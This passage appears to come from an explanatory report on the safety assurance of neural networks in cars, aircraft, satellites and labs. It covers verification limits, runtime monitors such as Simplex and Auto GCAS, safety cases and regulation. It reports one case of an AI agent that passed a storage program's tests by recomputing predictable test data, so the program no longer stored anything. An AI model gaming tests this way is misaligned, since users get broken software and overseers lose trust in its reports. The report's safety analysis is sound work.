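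The competition can't catch every false proof. Its organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a set about image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. These results may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and a mistake here would be hard to expose because the researchers who submitted the set had removed problems with easily found counterexamples.

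Some groups of problems test for this by hiding known counterexamples. It would be better for each tool to write out its proof so that a small, separate program could check it, as is already possible for the main seL4 proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such checking matters more as verifiers become easier to write. An AI coding tool produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, but few people are likely to have read all its code.

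### Rounding

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. SoftSign, a function in some networks, calculates x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic always rises as x rises. Manino and colleagues show that with ordinary 32-bit numbers, the result can fall as x rises. For x = 15 the computer returns 0.9375, but for a very slightly larger x it returns about 0.93749994.

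The difference is tiny, but a network may perform millions of such calculations. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change how they round, and the order can vary between processors or even between runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved that a verifier can be right about the exact network but wrong about the one that runs. None of the several leading verifiers they tested was sound for deployed networks.

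For an honestly built network, a safety margin should solve most of the problem. For example, if engineers know that rounding can't change y by more than 0.01, they could prove that y is at least 0.01 instead of at least 0. A margin doesn't protect against a malicious supplier, who could design a network to behave differently when deployed. To guard against that, engineers would have to fix the precision and order of operations in the product, and verify the network using exactly that arithmetic.

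Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including how it rounds numbers. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, the largest of which had 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and the wrong answer for 3%, and couldn't decide the rest. For now, tools that account for the deployed computer's rounding can't handle large networks, so these can only be checked with tools that mostly ignore it.

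### The requirement gap and the model gap

Even a perfect proof shows only that the software meets its written requirements under the modelled conditions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and "model gap" for the difference between the modelled conditions and the real world.

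In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a program for storing data. It made the program six times faster, and the new version passed every test, but it no longer stored the data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each value when a test read it. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a storage program must store what its users give it. There was also a model gap, because real data, unlike the test data, isn't predictable.

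Two earlier examples show the same gaps. Engineers could have proved that the Boeing 737 MAX software met its specification, and both crashes would still have happened. The planner that didn't correct for the delay in its position data shows the model gap, because engineers could have proved that it always brakes in time by assuming that the data arrives instantly.

Engineers can narrow both gaps. If they think of the delay, they can add it to the model, try to prove the property again, and discover the missing subtraction when the proof fails. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed, because people often recognize bad behaviour only when they see it, and a list of every relevant condition in the world would have to be a perfect model.

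### Why robustness isn't recognition

The requirement gap is especially wide for a pedestrian detector. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, contrast the requirement "Always detect pedestrians" with the network's input, a grid of raw pixels. Nobody has a definition of a pedestrian in terms of those pixels, which a proof would need.

Verification researchers usually prove robustness instead. They take a particular photograph c and prove that

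f(c + d) = f(c) for every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

This proof rules out adversarial examples of size ε or less around that photograph. But if the pedestrian takes half a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than ε, and the proof no longer applies. The formula requires only that the answer stay the same, so a detector that always reports an empty road satisfies it.

Researchers can exclude that useless detector by choosing photographs of pedestrians and requiring the correct answer for each. Suppose a team does this for 100,000 photographs and every proof succeeds. If the photographs are a random sample of what the car will encounter, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the detector would fail this check on fewer than 3 in 100,000 such scenes. This is stronger than an ordinary test result because each proof covers a whole neighbourhood of similar images. However, the team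 is again relying on a sample. If it contains no wheelchair users, the proofs don't show how well the detector finds them.

Some researchers have tried to make the allowed changes more realistic. One group of problems in the competition covers every view from a slightly moved camera, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 problems, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group uses a second neural network to generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly. These proofs cover a more meaningful range of scenes, but only as the generator draws them, which creates a new model gap.

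ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can express "straight ahead and approaching" as a few ranges of numbers. The same is true of many networks that control a motor or a valve. But in a car, the distance to a pedestrian usually comes from a perception network, and a proof about the controller depends on that distance being right.

### Is it worth building safety on proofs?

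Some researchers want proof to play a much larger role in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024 by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers of high-stakes systems supply a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The main advantage is that a proof still holds when an attacker chooses the inputs, as long as the model covers what the attacker can do. The approach also forces developers to state their assumptions, as the seL4 team did. The work needed to write proofs used to be a strong objection, but AI systems that write them are weakening it.

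Sceptics reply that deciding which statements amount to safety is harder than proving them. If proofs become easy to produce, developers will be able to prove many more statements, but somebody will still have to make that decision. A proof of the wrong requirement could even do harm if a manager or regulator takes "proved safe" to mean more than it does.

The sceptics are right about perception, at least for now, because nobody has specified what counts as a pedestrian well enough to support a proof. Their argument is much weaker where people can measure the danger directly. For automated laboratories, *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes writing the safe operating conditions as a list of inequalities, such as a maximum temperature, a maximum pressure and areas that a robot arm must not enter. A chemist can read the list and spot a wrong limit. Rules about which chemicals must not mix are harder to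 get right, because the list will omit any dangerous combination that nobody thought of.

Even a narrow proof can be useful. A proof that a steering command never exceeds a safe angle rules out one way of crashing, though it doesn't show that the car will steer around a child. A failed proof may be even more useful, because the counterexample gives engineers a specific fault to fix before anyone gets hurt. Where the safety limits are simple, engineers may not need to verify the network, because they can prove that a small monitor between the network and the machine enforces those limits.

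## Can a system stay safe when its AI component fails?

Engineers who can't prove that a learned component is safe can still limit what it is able to do. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested that a separate process should continually watch an AI system, check that it behaves as its designers intended, and step in or raise an alarm if it doesn't. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally used to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three parts:

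- The main controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify.
- The runtime monitor watches the system in operation and gives control to the backup when the system is about to break a safety condition.

The backup doesn't have to be able to do the main controller's job (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). In a car, it might only brake. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, the monitor and the backup get no harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to verify them again when the main controller changes. A carmaker could retrain its driving model every week and keep its existing proof for the monitor and the braking backup.

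The main controller still has to be fairly good. If the backup has to take over every few minutes, the car is useless, and each takeover is another chance for the backup to fail.

### When the backup has to take over

A car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. If a car is travelling at speed v, takes time t to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

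d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is 10 + 33.3, or about 43 metres. The monitor must therefore order the car to brake before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below 43 metres.

This figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If a faulty main controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for that half-second, the car needs about 49 metres. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 60 metres even without the acceleration. A monitor that still used 43 metres on that road would let the car hit the obstacle at about 11.5 metres per second (42 km/h). Engineers can add a margin to cover these cases, but a large margin makes the car brake unnecessarily.

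The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues used a small neural network to balance a pendulum upright. They combined the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region where they expected the backup could recover. The monitor switched to the backup at 1 and returned control to the network only below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers might have swapped many times a second. The monitor also switched to the backup if the network's answer came late. The slowest answer took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds allowed, so a late one was a real possibility.

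In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently after it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The version in that paper retrains the network after an unsafe command and then lets it try again. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) dropped the requirement to verify the backup in advance. Its system checks each plan during operation and falls back on the last plan that passed, so even the backup can be a neural network.

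A monitor can also correct a command instead of replacing the controller. *Safe-SDL* describes a filter for automated laboratories that makes the smallest change to a command needed to keep the equipment within its limits. The closer the equipment is to a limit, the more slowly the filter lets it approach. Suppose a reactor must stay below 200°C and the filter allows the temperature to rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining margin. At 150°C the AI may heat the reactor by 5°C a minute, at 190°C by 1°C, and at 200°C not at all. This works only if the cooling is strong enough to keep the temperature from rising faster than the filter allows.

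### What the monitor can't see

The braking rule depends on an accurate distance. Suppose the monitor gets the distance from the same perception software as the main controller, and the software reports a gap that is 15 metres too large. The monitor orders the car to brake when the reported gap is 43 metres, but the real gap is 28. The car hits the obstacle at about 13 metres a second (48 km/h). If an attacker hides the obstacle from the sensor completely, the monitor never orders the car to brake. The proof that the car stops within 43 metres is still correct in both cases, but the monitor acts too late or not at all.

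Nesti and colleagues tried to avoid this problem on a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its monitor ran conventional code that used only lidar, not the camera. But the neural network that steered the rover used the same lidar distances. The spoofing attacks that hid a pedestrian from a lidar would therefore have misled both the monitor and the network. A monitor protects best against a bad sensor when it has its own sensor of a different kind.

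A monitor also enforces only the rules that its designers gave it. In driving tests with faulty commands, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that preventing collisions wasn't enough to keep the car doing what it was supposed to do. In the Waymo school-bus cases, for example, the cars drove past the buses even though their collision avoidance was working. A rule against passing a stopped school bus would have helped, but the monitor would then have to recognize school buses, which probably takes a neural network. A monitor that used one would have some of the same machine-learning weaknesses that it was supposed to make up for by being simple.

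### Two channels with a shared weakness

Most aircraft have three or four copies of important equipment and let them vote to find a faulty one, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). Redundancy looks extremely powerful on paper. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in

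1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels. These failures alone happen once in 20,000 demands (0.05 × 1/1,000), so the pair fails about 50 times as often as in the simple calculation. A third channel doesn't help if the same cause disables it too, but reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 5% to 1% lowers the pair's failure rate to about 1 in 90,000 demands.

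When redundant units run identical software, the proportion of failures they share can be close to 100%. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, carried two navigation units running the same program. Both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other because of the same number overflow, and the rocket broke up. Using separately written programs helps less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from one specification and ran each on a million tests. Different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because people find the same cases difficult.

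Two pedestrian detectors trained on similar photographs have similar problems. Even if they rarely fail together on average, they might both miss most people in wheelchairs. Developers should therefore measure how often both detectors fail at once, separately for each group of pedestrians and for conditions such as darkness and rain.

### Results from aircraft and satellites

The most successful monitor of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used in fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

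Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it began this recovery now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system acts when the path comes too close to the ground, a more complicated version of the car's stopping-distance rule. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is the older source. Both organizations helped develop the system, but the US Navy also finds the results convincing. The Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

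Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds were left.

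In an F-16 the main controller is a human, and Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. There is much less evidence about monitors for learned controllers. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first neural network to control a satellite's orientation in orbit, on 30 October 2025. A monitor would turn the network off if, for example, the satellite rotated faster than 20° per second. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reports that in later trials the network pointed the satellite to within 1° on each axis in seven out of seven attempts, compared with three out of seven for the conventional controller. However, nobody had tuned the conventional controller for high performance.

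The monitor never had to intervene, so the flights are evidence for the network but not much evidence that the monitor would have worked. The same is true of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that a machine-learning system flew in practice dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base reports that safety pilots could disconnect the AI but never had to. To test a monitor, engineers need to make the main controller fail on purpose or create an emergency. Nesti and colleagues did this by throwing a cardboard box in front of their rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. This is encouraging, but stopping a slow rover in a corridor is very different from stopping a car in traffic.

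### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check for signs that the network is in a situation it can't handle, rather than measuring the distance to an obstacle. They might look at the network's confidence in its output, or compare its internal activity with the activity that the training data produced. This could help with dangers that nobody has written a rule for. However, networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence when the input is unlike their training data.

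*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026), by Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, reports a test on a small satellite in which a neural network had to point a sensor within 30° of a target and keep it at least 45° from the Sun. A second model predicted how well the network would perform. The predicted score began to fall after about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so operators would have had almost six minutes' warning.

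But the network missed the target because it was correctly turning away from the Sun, so a monitor that switched to a backup whenever the score fell might have interrupted a sensible manoeuvre. The model's separate score for unfamiliar inputs stayed low because the situation resembled the simulations. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues don't report how often either score is wrong.

Such detectors often have high error rates. Researchers commonly set a detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. In 2021, Rui Huang and Yixuan Li did this with a network trained on a large set of everyday photographs. A simple detector based on the network's confidence accepted roughly three-quarters of the unfamiliar pictures, and their own method accepted about 40%. Later methods do better, but the usual setting still rejects 5% of familiar inputs. At that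 rate, a car that examined ten familiar pictures a second would get a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million scenes include 100 unfamiliar ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 familiar scenes, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

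Whether this is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm only delays the lift by a few seconds. A car could similarly respond to an unfamiliar scene by slowing down a little and leaving a larger gap, since it can't make an emergency stop every time.

### When stopping isn't safe

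A satellite's backup can be very simple. *LeLaR* describes one that stops sending commands and lets the satellite drift, which is safe because the satellite still collects enough solar power while tumbling. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that a robot holding or touching something may instead need to keep its grip or back away carefully.

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. It can circle at a safe height until somebody takes over, but it has to land when fuel runs low. Garmin's Autoland, a backup for when the pilot is incapacitated, has to choose an airport, send messages to air traffic control and land the aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). More than 2,500 aircraft have it, but it has only one recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). A backup this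 complicated needs nearly as much assurance as an autopilot, and that one successful landing can't show how often it would fail.

Medical devices can have the same problem. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's insulin. Too much insulin can kill quickly, but giving none is dangerous within hours. The backup therefore has to keep delivering insulin, perhaps at a low rate that a doctor set beforehand.

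Stopping or pulling over is usually safe for a car, but not always. After the 2023 collision in San Francisco, the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because it tried to pull over. A whole fleet can also stop at once if its backup depends on remote staff who can't help every car. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road, some of them at junctions. Waymo said the cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that so many asked at once that the answers were delayed.

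### Keeping attackers away from the backup

If an attacker takes over the computer that runs the neural network, the monitor can handle this like any other failure of the main controller. That works only if the attacker can't also reach the monitor, the backup or their sensors.

Nesti and colleagues ran both sides of their rover on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that keeps parts of a computer apart. The neural network was on the side with internet access, while the monitor, backup, lidar and motors were on the side without it. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands, up to a maximum of 2 metres a second. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course. The researchers concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack, and the experiment didn't test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor.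 A drawback of the separation was that the team had to assign every sensor and connection to one side and reserve two processor cores for the safety functions.

Attackers have targeted safety systems. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malware on the controllers designed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The malware is called Triton and is unrelated to NVIDIA's server of the same name. Somebody had left a physical key on the controllers in the position that allowed reprogramming. The intruders were discovered because they accidentally triggered a shutdown. If they had succeeded, the plant could have lost its protection without anybody noticing.

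Signed updates make it harder to get malicious software into a machine. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each release, and the machine refuses any release whose signature doesn't match. This stops an outsider from installing a fake update, but it doesn't stop an intruder who alters the software before the company signs it. The machine also has to refuse old releases, because an attacker could send a genuine one with a known flaw. It's safer still to update the monitor rarely and separately from the main controller, so that one bad release can't disable both.

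In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners tell operators of industrial plants to separate the networks and to include AI failures in their existing safety and incident plans. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

Manual control is a realistic backup when there is time to use it. If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation and take over, a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 100 metres in that time, more than twice its stopping distance. An operator with an hour before a tank overheats can walk over and close a valve. But the operator needs a gauge that doesn't get its reading from the compromised system, a valve that works by hand, and recent practice using both.

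## What must a developer show, and how is a safety case built?

A developer who has tested a pedestrian detector, proved a few of its properties and added a monitor must still convince others that the whole car is safe enough to use. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear and aviation engineers wrote safety cases long before there was demand for them in AI.

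*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in daylight". The evidence might be a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. A test in which a detector found 99% of the pedestrians supports the claim only if the test pictures resemble the roads where the car will drive and missing 1% is acceptable. Engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that would invalidate the argument if it were true. One defeater here would be that the team took all its test pictures in summer.

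### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

The best-known method for building a safety case for machine learning comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete example for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a car simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds that the car will hit something within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera picture, and the car brakes if the network sees a pedestrian. The team went through the stages like this:

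1. To set the scope, they identified two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something else, which they call ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.
2. They turned the hazards into requirements with numbers. For example, the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and may make at most one false detection per 1,000 pictures within 80 metres.
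3. They generated simulated pictures and checked that these covered the right distances, positions and people. Half the pedestrians were men, because men account for more than half of pedestrian deaths in Sweden.
4. They trained the network and tested it. It missed only about 0.3% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it made 4.2 false detections per 1,000 pictures, four times the limit. A second network, which rejects pictures unlike the training data, cut this to 0.12 per 1,000. It also rejected 20 correct detections.
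5. For verification, they used pictures that had played no part in training, and kept the simulated children for this stage.
6. They put the network into the simulated car and defined 38 driving scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with an object such as a cone.

In a much shortened version of the resulting case, the top claim might be that SMIRK brakes if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian.

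| Supporting claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians in time | It missed about 0.3% within 50 metres | The requirement covers only upright pedestrians, which leaves out wheelchair users |
| It ignores everything else | It made 0.12 false detections per 1,000 pictures | The simulator offered only simple shapes, such as cones and spheres, as other objects |
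| The pictures represent the roads where the car will drive | The team checked distances, positions and colours | Real cameras have dirt, glare and noise |
| The car acts on a detection in time | The simulated driving scenarios | Real brakes or computers are slower than simulated ones |

The first defeater is the most serious because more testing can't remove it. The team would have to change the requirement and then the data.

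SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the AMLAS process required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. A safety case for a robotaxi in a city would be much larger.

The method also doesn't determine how safe a system must be. Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to supply an acceptable level of risk, perhaps from an existing system, a standard or the views of experts and users. SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the SMIRK team then checked that the system could work with it. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a carmaker would have to explain why 93% is enough to protect people.

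### Where an attack breaks the argument

Borg and colleagues left attacks out of their safety case because the standard they followed for harm without a malfunction (SOTIF) excludes them. *Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of what such a case can miss, in which an attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes the thresholds in a car's perception software.

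In SMIRK, the neural network gives each detection a confidence score, and the team set the threshold for accepting a detection at 0.448. An attacker who raised the threshold to 0.999 could make the car ignore pedestrians without changing the neural network. The test results in the safety case would still be accurate, but only for software the car no longer runs. The safety case must therefore also show that the car runs the software the team tested. This requires evidence about signing keys, update servers and access to the car's computer, which tests on pedestrian images don't provide.

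Zhao reports that British government guidance treats a safety case that ignores security as incomplete. The Safety-Security Assurance Framework, by Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, has separate teams work on safety and security and exchange information at agreed points, so one team doesn't have to write a single merged argument. In the SMIRK example, the safety team would tell the security team that an altered threshold could kill someone, and the security team would report how an attacker might alter it.

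The main reason for keeping safety and security arguments separate is that safety engineers often argue from failure rates, which are little help in predicting what a deliberate attacker will do. Security engineers argue from what an attacker would need. For example, they might keep the signing key in hardware that never releases it and require two people to approve each release.

A conventional safety case mostly stays valid until somebody changes the system's design or use, but a security argument can fail as soon as someone publishes a flaw, even though nothing in the car has changed. Somebody then has to recheck the safety claims that depend on it. Lee and colleagues point out a similar problem for systems built on another company's language model, because the supplier may update the model without notice.

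### Looking for accidents and attacks together

Some hazard analyses cover both. STPA-Sec, developed by William Young and Nancy Leveson, starts from the commands that control a system and asks when each would be dangerous. Analysts then look for causes, whether accidental or deliberate. For a car's brakes, part of the result might be:

| Dangerous behaviour | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
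|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian | Low sun dazzles the camera | A malicious update raises the detection threshold |
| Hard braking on a clear road | The network mistakes a cone for a person | Somebody puts up a life-sized photograph |
| Braking too late | An overloaded computer delays the picture | An intruder floods the car's internal network with messages |

Another method, FMVEA, adds vulnerabilities and attacks to the tables engineers already use to list how each part can fail. It is easier to adopt, but a table organized by part can miss accidents in which every part works as designed.

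These analyses identify protections that work against both faults and attacks. For example, a maximum age for pictures helps whether a fault or an intruder delayed them. They also show that safety features can help attackers. Zhao's examples are remote diagnosis, emergency maintenance passwords and wireless updates.

Safety and security sometimes conflict. An emergency stop should work for anyone, without a password, but a plant's owner doesn't want everyone on the network to be able to stop the machinery. A physical button beside the machine mostly solves this problem.

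It's less clear how much joint analysis helps overall. Zhao cites a recent review that found plenty of research on how security affects safety, but a lack of models that explicitly handle effects in both directions. Analysts also can't list attacks they haven't thought of.

### Do safety cases confirm what their authors already believe?

In 2011, Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to explain away contrary evidence.

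The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and they had left open about 40% of the hazards they identified. A robotaxi company with millions of accident-free miles could easily make the same assumption about its cars.

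Someone other than the developer can review the safety case. Lee and colleagues assign this review to government bodies or accredited outside organizations. Outside reviewers are less attached to the conclusion, but the developer often pays them and chooses which documents they see. If they get only a summary of the tests, they can't find problems that appear only in the raw data.

Another reply is to search for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false. The team asks what would make the claim false, rather than whether the evidence looks good, and records each answer and how it dealt with it. Under this approach, the open hazards in the Nimrod case would have counted against the conclusion until somebody resolved them. The search works best if the people doing it benefit from finding defeaters, as security testers benefit from breaking in.

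Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also want a stricter argument, in which each step is deductive, meaning that its conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are true. They accept that traditional assurance is often slow and expensive, but think that more rigour is the remedy and that assurance can then help innovation.

For example, if a detector found 99.7% of the pedestrians in a test, deducing that it is good enough for the road also requires the claims that the test represents the road and that 99.7% is enough. Each added claim needs evidence, which means more work, but a reviewer can challenge it directly.

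Assurance 2.0 makes bias easier to detect but can't prevent it. A team that wants to believe its car is safe can also believe that its test images represent real road conditions. The three replies therefore depend on each other. Independent review probably matters most, because the argument should be read by someone who doubts its conclusion.

### Vehicles in the United States

Car manufacturers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. No federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. The law requires the standards to be specific and objective, which suits a test of stopping distance better than a judgement about driving. No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives.

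The federal regulator, NHTSA, acts mostly after vehicles are sold. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days, then notify owners and repair the vehicles for free, even if the defect doesn't violate any standard. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative, demand documents and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.

The five days begin when a company concludes that it has a defect, but NHTSA can penalize one that should have concluded this sooner. By the time a software recall becomes public, the company has often already made the repair. Waymo filed its school-bus recall 11 weeks after the first known event, and had already updated the cars by then.

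NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2026 it asked to renew these requirements in a lighter form that focuses on safety-critical information. The request fits a wider policy of regulatory relief for manufacturers, described in Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

US federal law doesn't require a safety case for self-driving vehicles. In July 2026 NHTSA began to update its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists safety cases among the possible chapters. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles.

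States can be stricter. California requires a permit for driverless cars, so its Department of Motor Vehicles could bar Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 without ordering a recall.

### The UN's vehicle rules

European countries, Japan and many others use type approval, in which a public authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. They base much of this approval on shared UN regulations.

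Under UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, the approval authority first audits how the manufacturer handles cyber risks over a vehicle's life, then examines the risk assessment, protections and tests for each vehicle type. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the authority must share information about its assessment with other authorities at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, so that they can comment. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to benefit from choosing a lenient country.

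UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering, keep track of which software each vehicle type runs, and work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. The weakness is that the rule relies on the manufacturer to recognize such an effect in the first place. Waymo apparently didn't realize that its August 2025 release would affect how its cars treated school buses, so a rule like this might not have stopped the release.

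On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audited safety management, credible tests, a data recorder and continued monitoring on the road among the requirements. Gardner's *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (2026) says that the manufacturer must present a safety case and that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

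The rules don't quantify that standard. The draft that Sidley analysed requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no maximum crash rate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach avoids a driving test that companies could design their cars to pass, but it depends heavily on whether the authority has people who can find flaws in a long technical argument.

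The rules come in two versions because the countries have different legal systems. The global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, which decide for themselves whether to adopt it. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write it into law.

UN Regulation 185, the version for type-approval countries, will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The EU already has its own approval rules for automated driving, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds national authorization and operator licences, but in July 2026 the government still had to write much of the detail.

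### The EU's rules for AI and connected products

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where relevant, they need protection against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. Article 15 is one of the few legal requirements to mention such attacks directly, but nobody has to comply with it yet.

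The requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including safety components in some critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

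Cars and aircraft have always come under their own safety laws instead of the EU AI Act, and the amendment did the same for machinery. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI that only improves performance or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. A program that saves energy at a waterworks is therefore exempt if its failure could only waste electricity, but not if it could disrupt the disinfection of drinking water.

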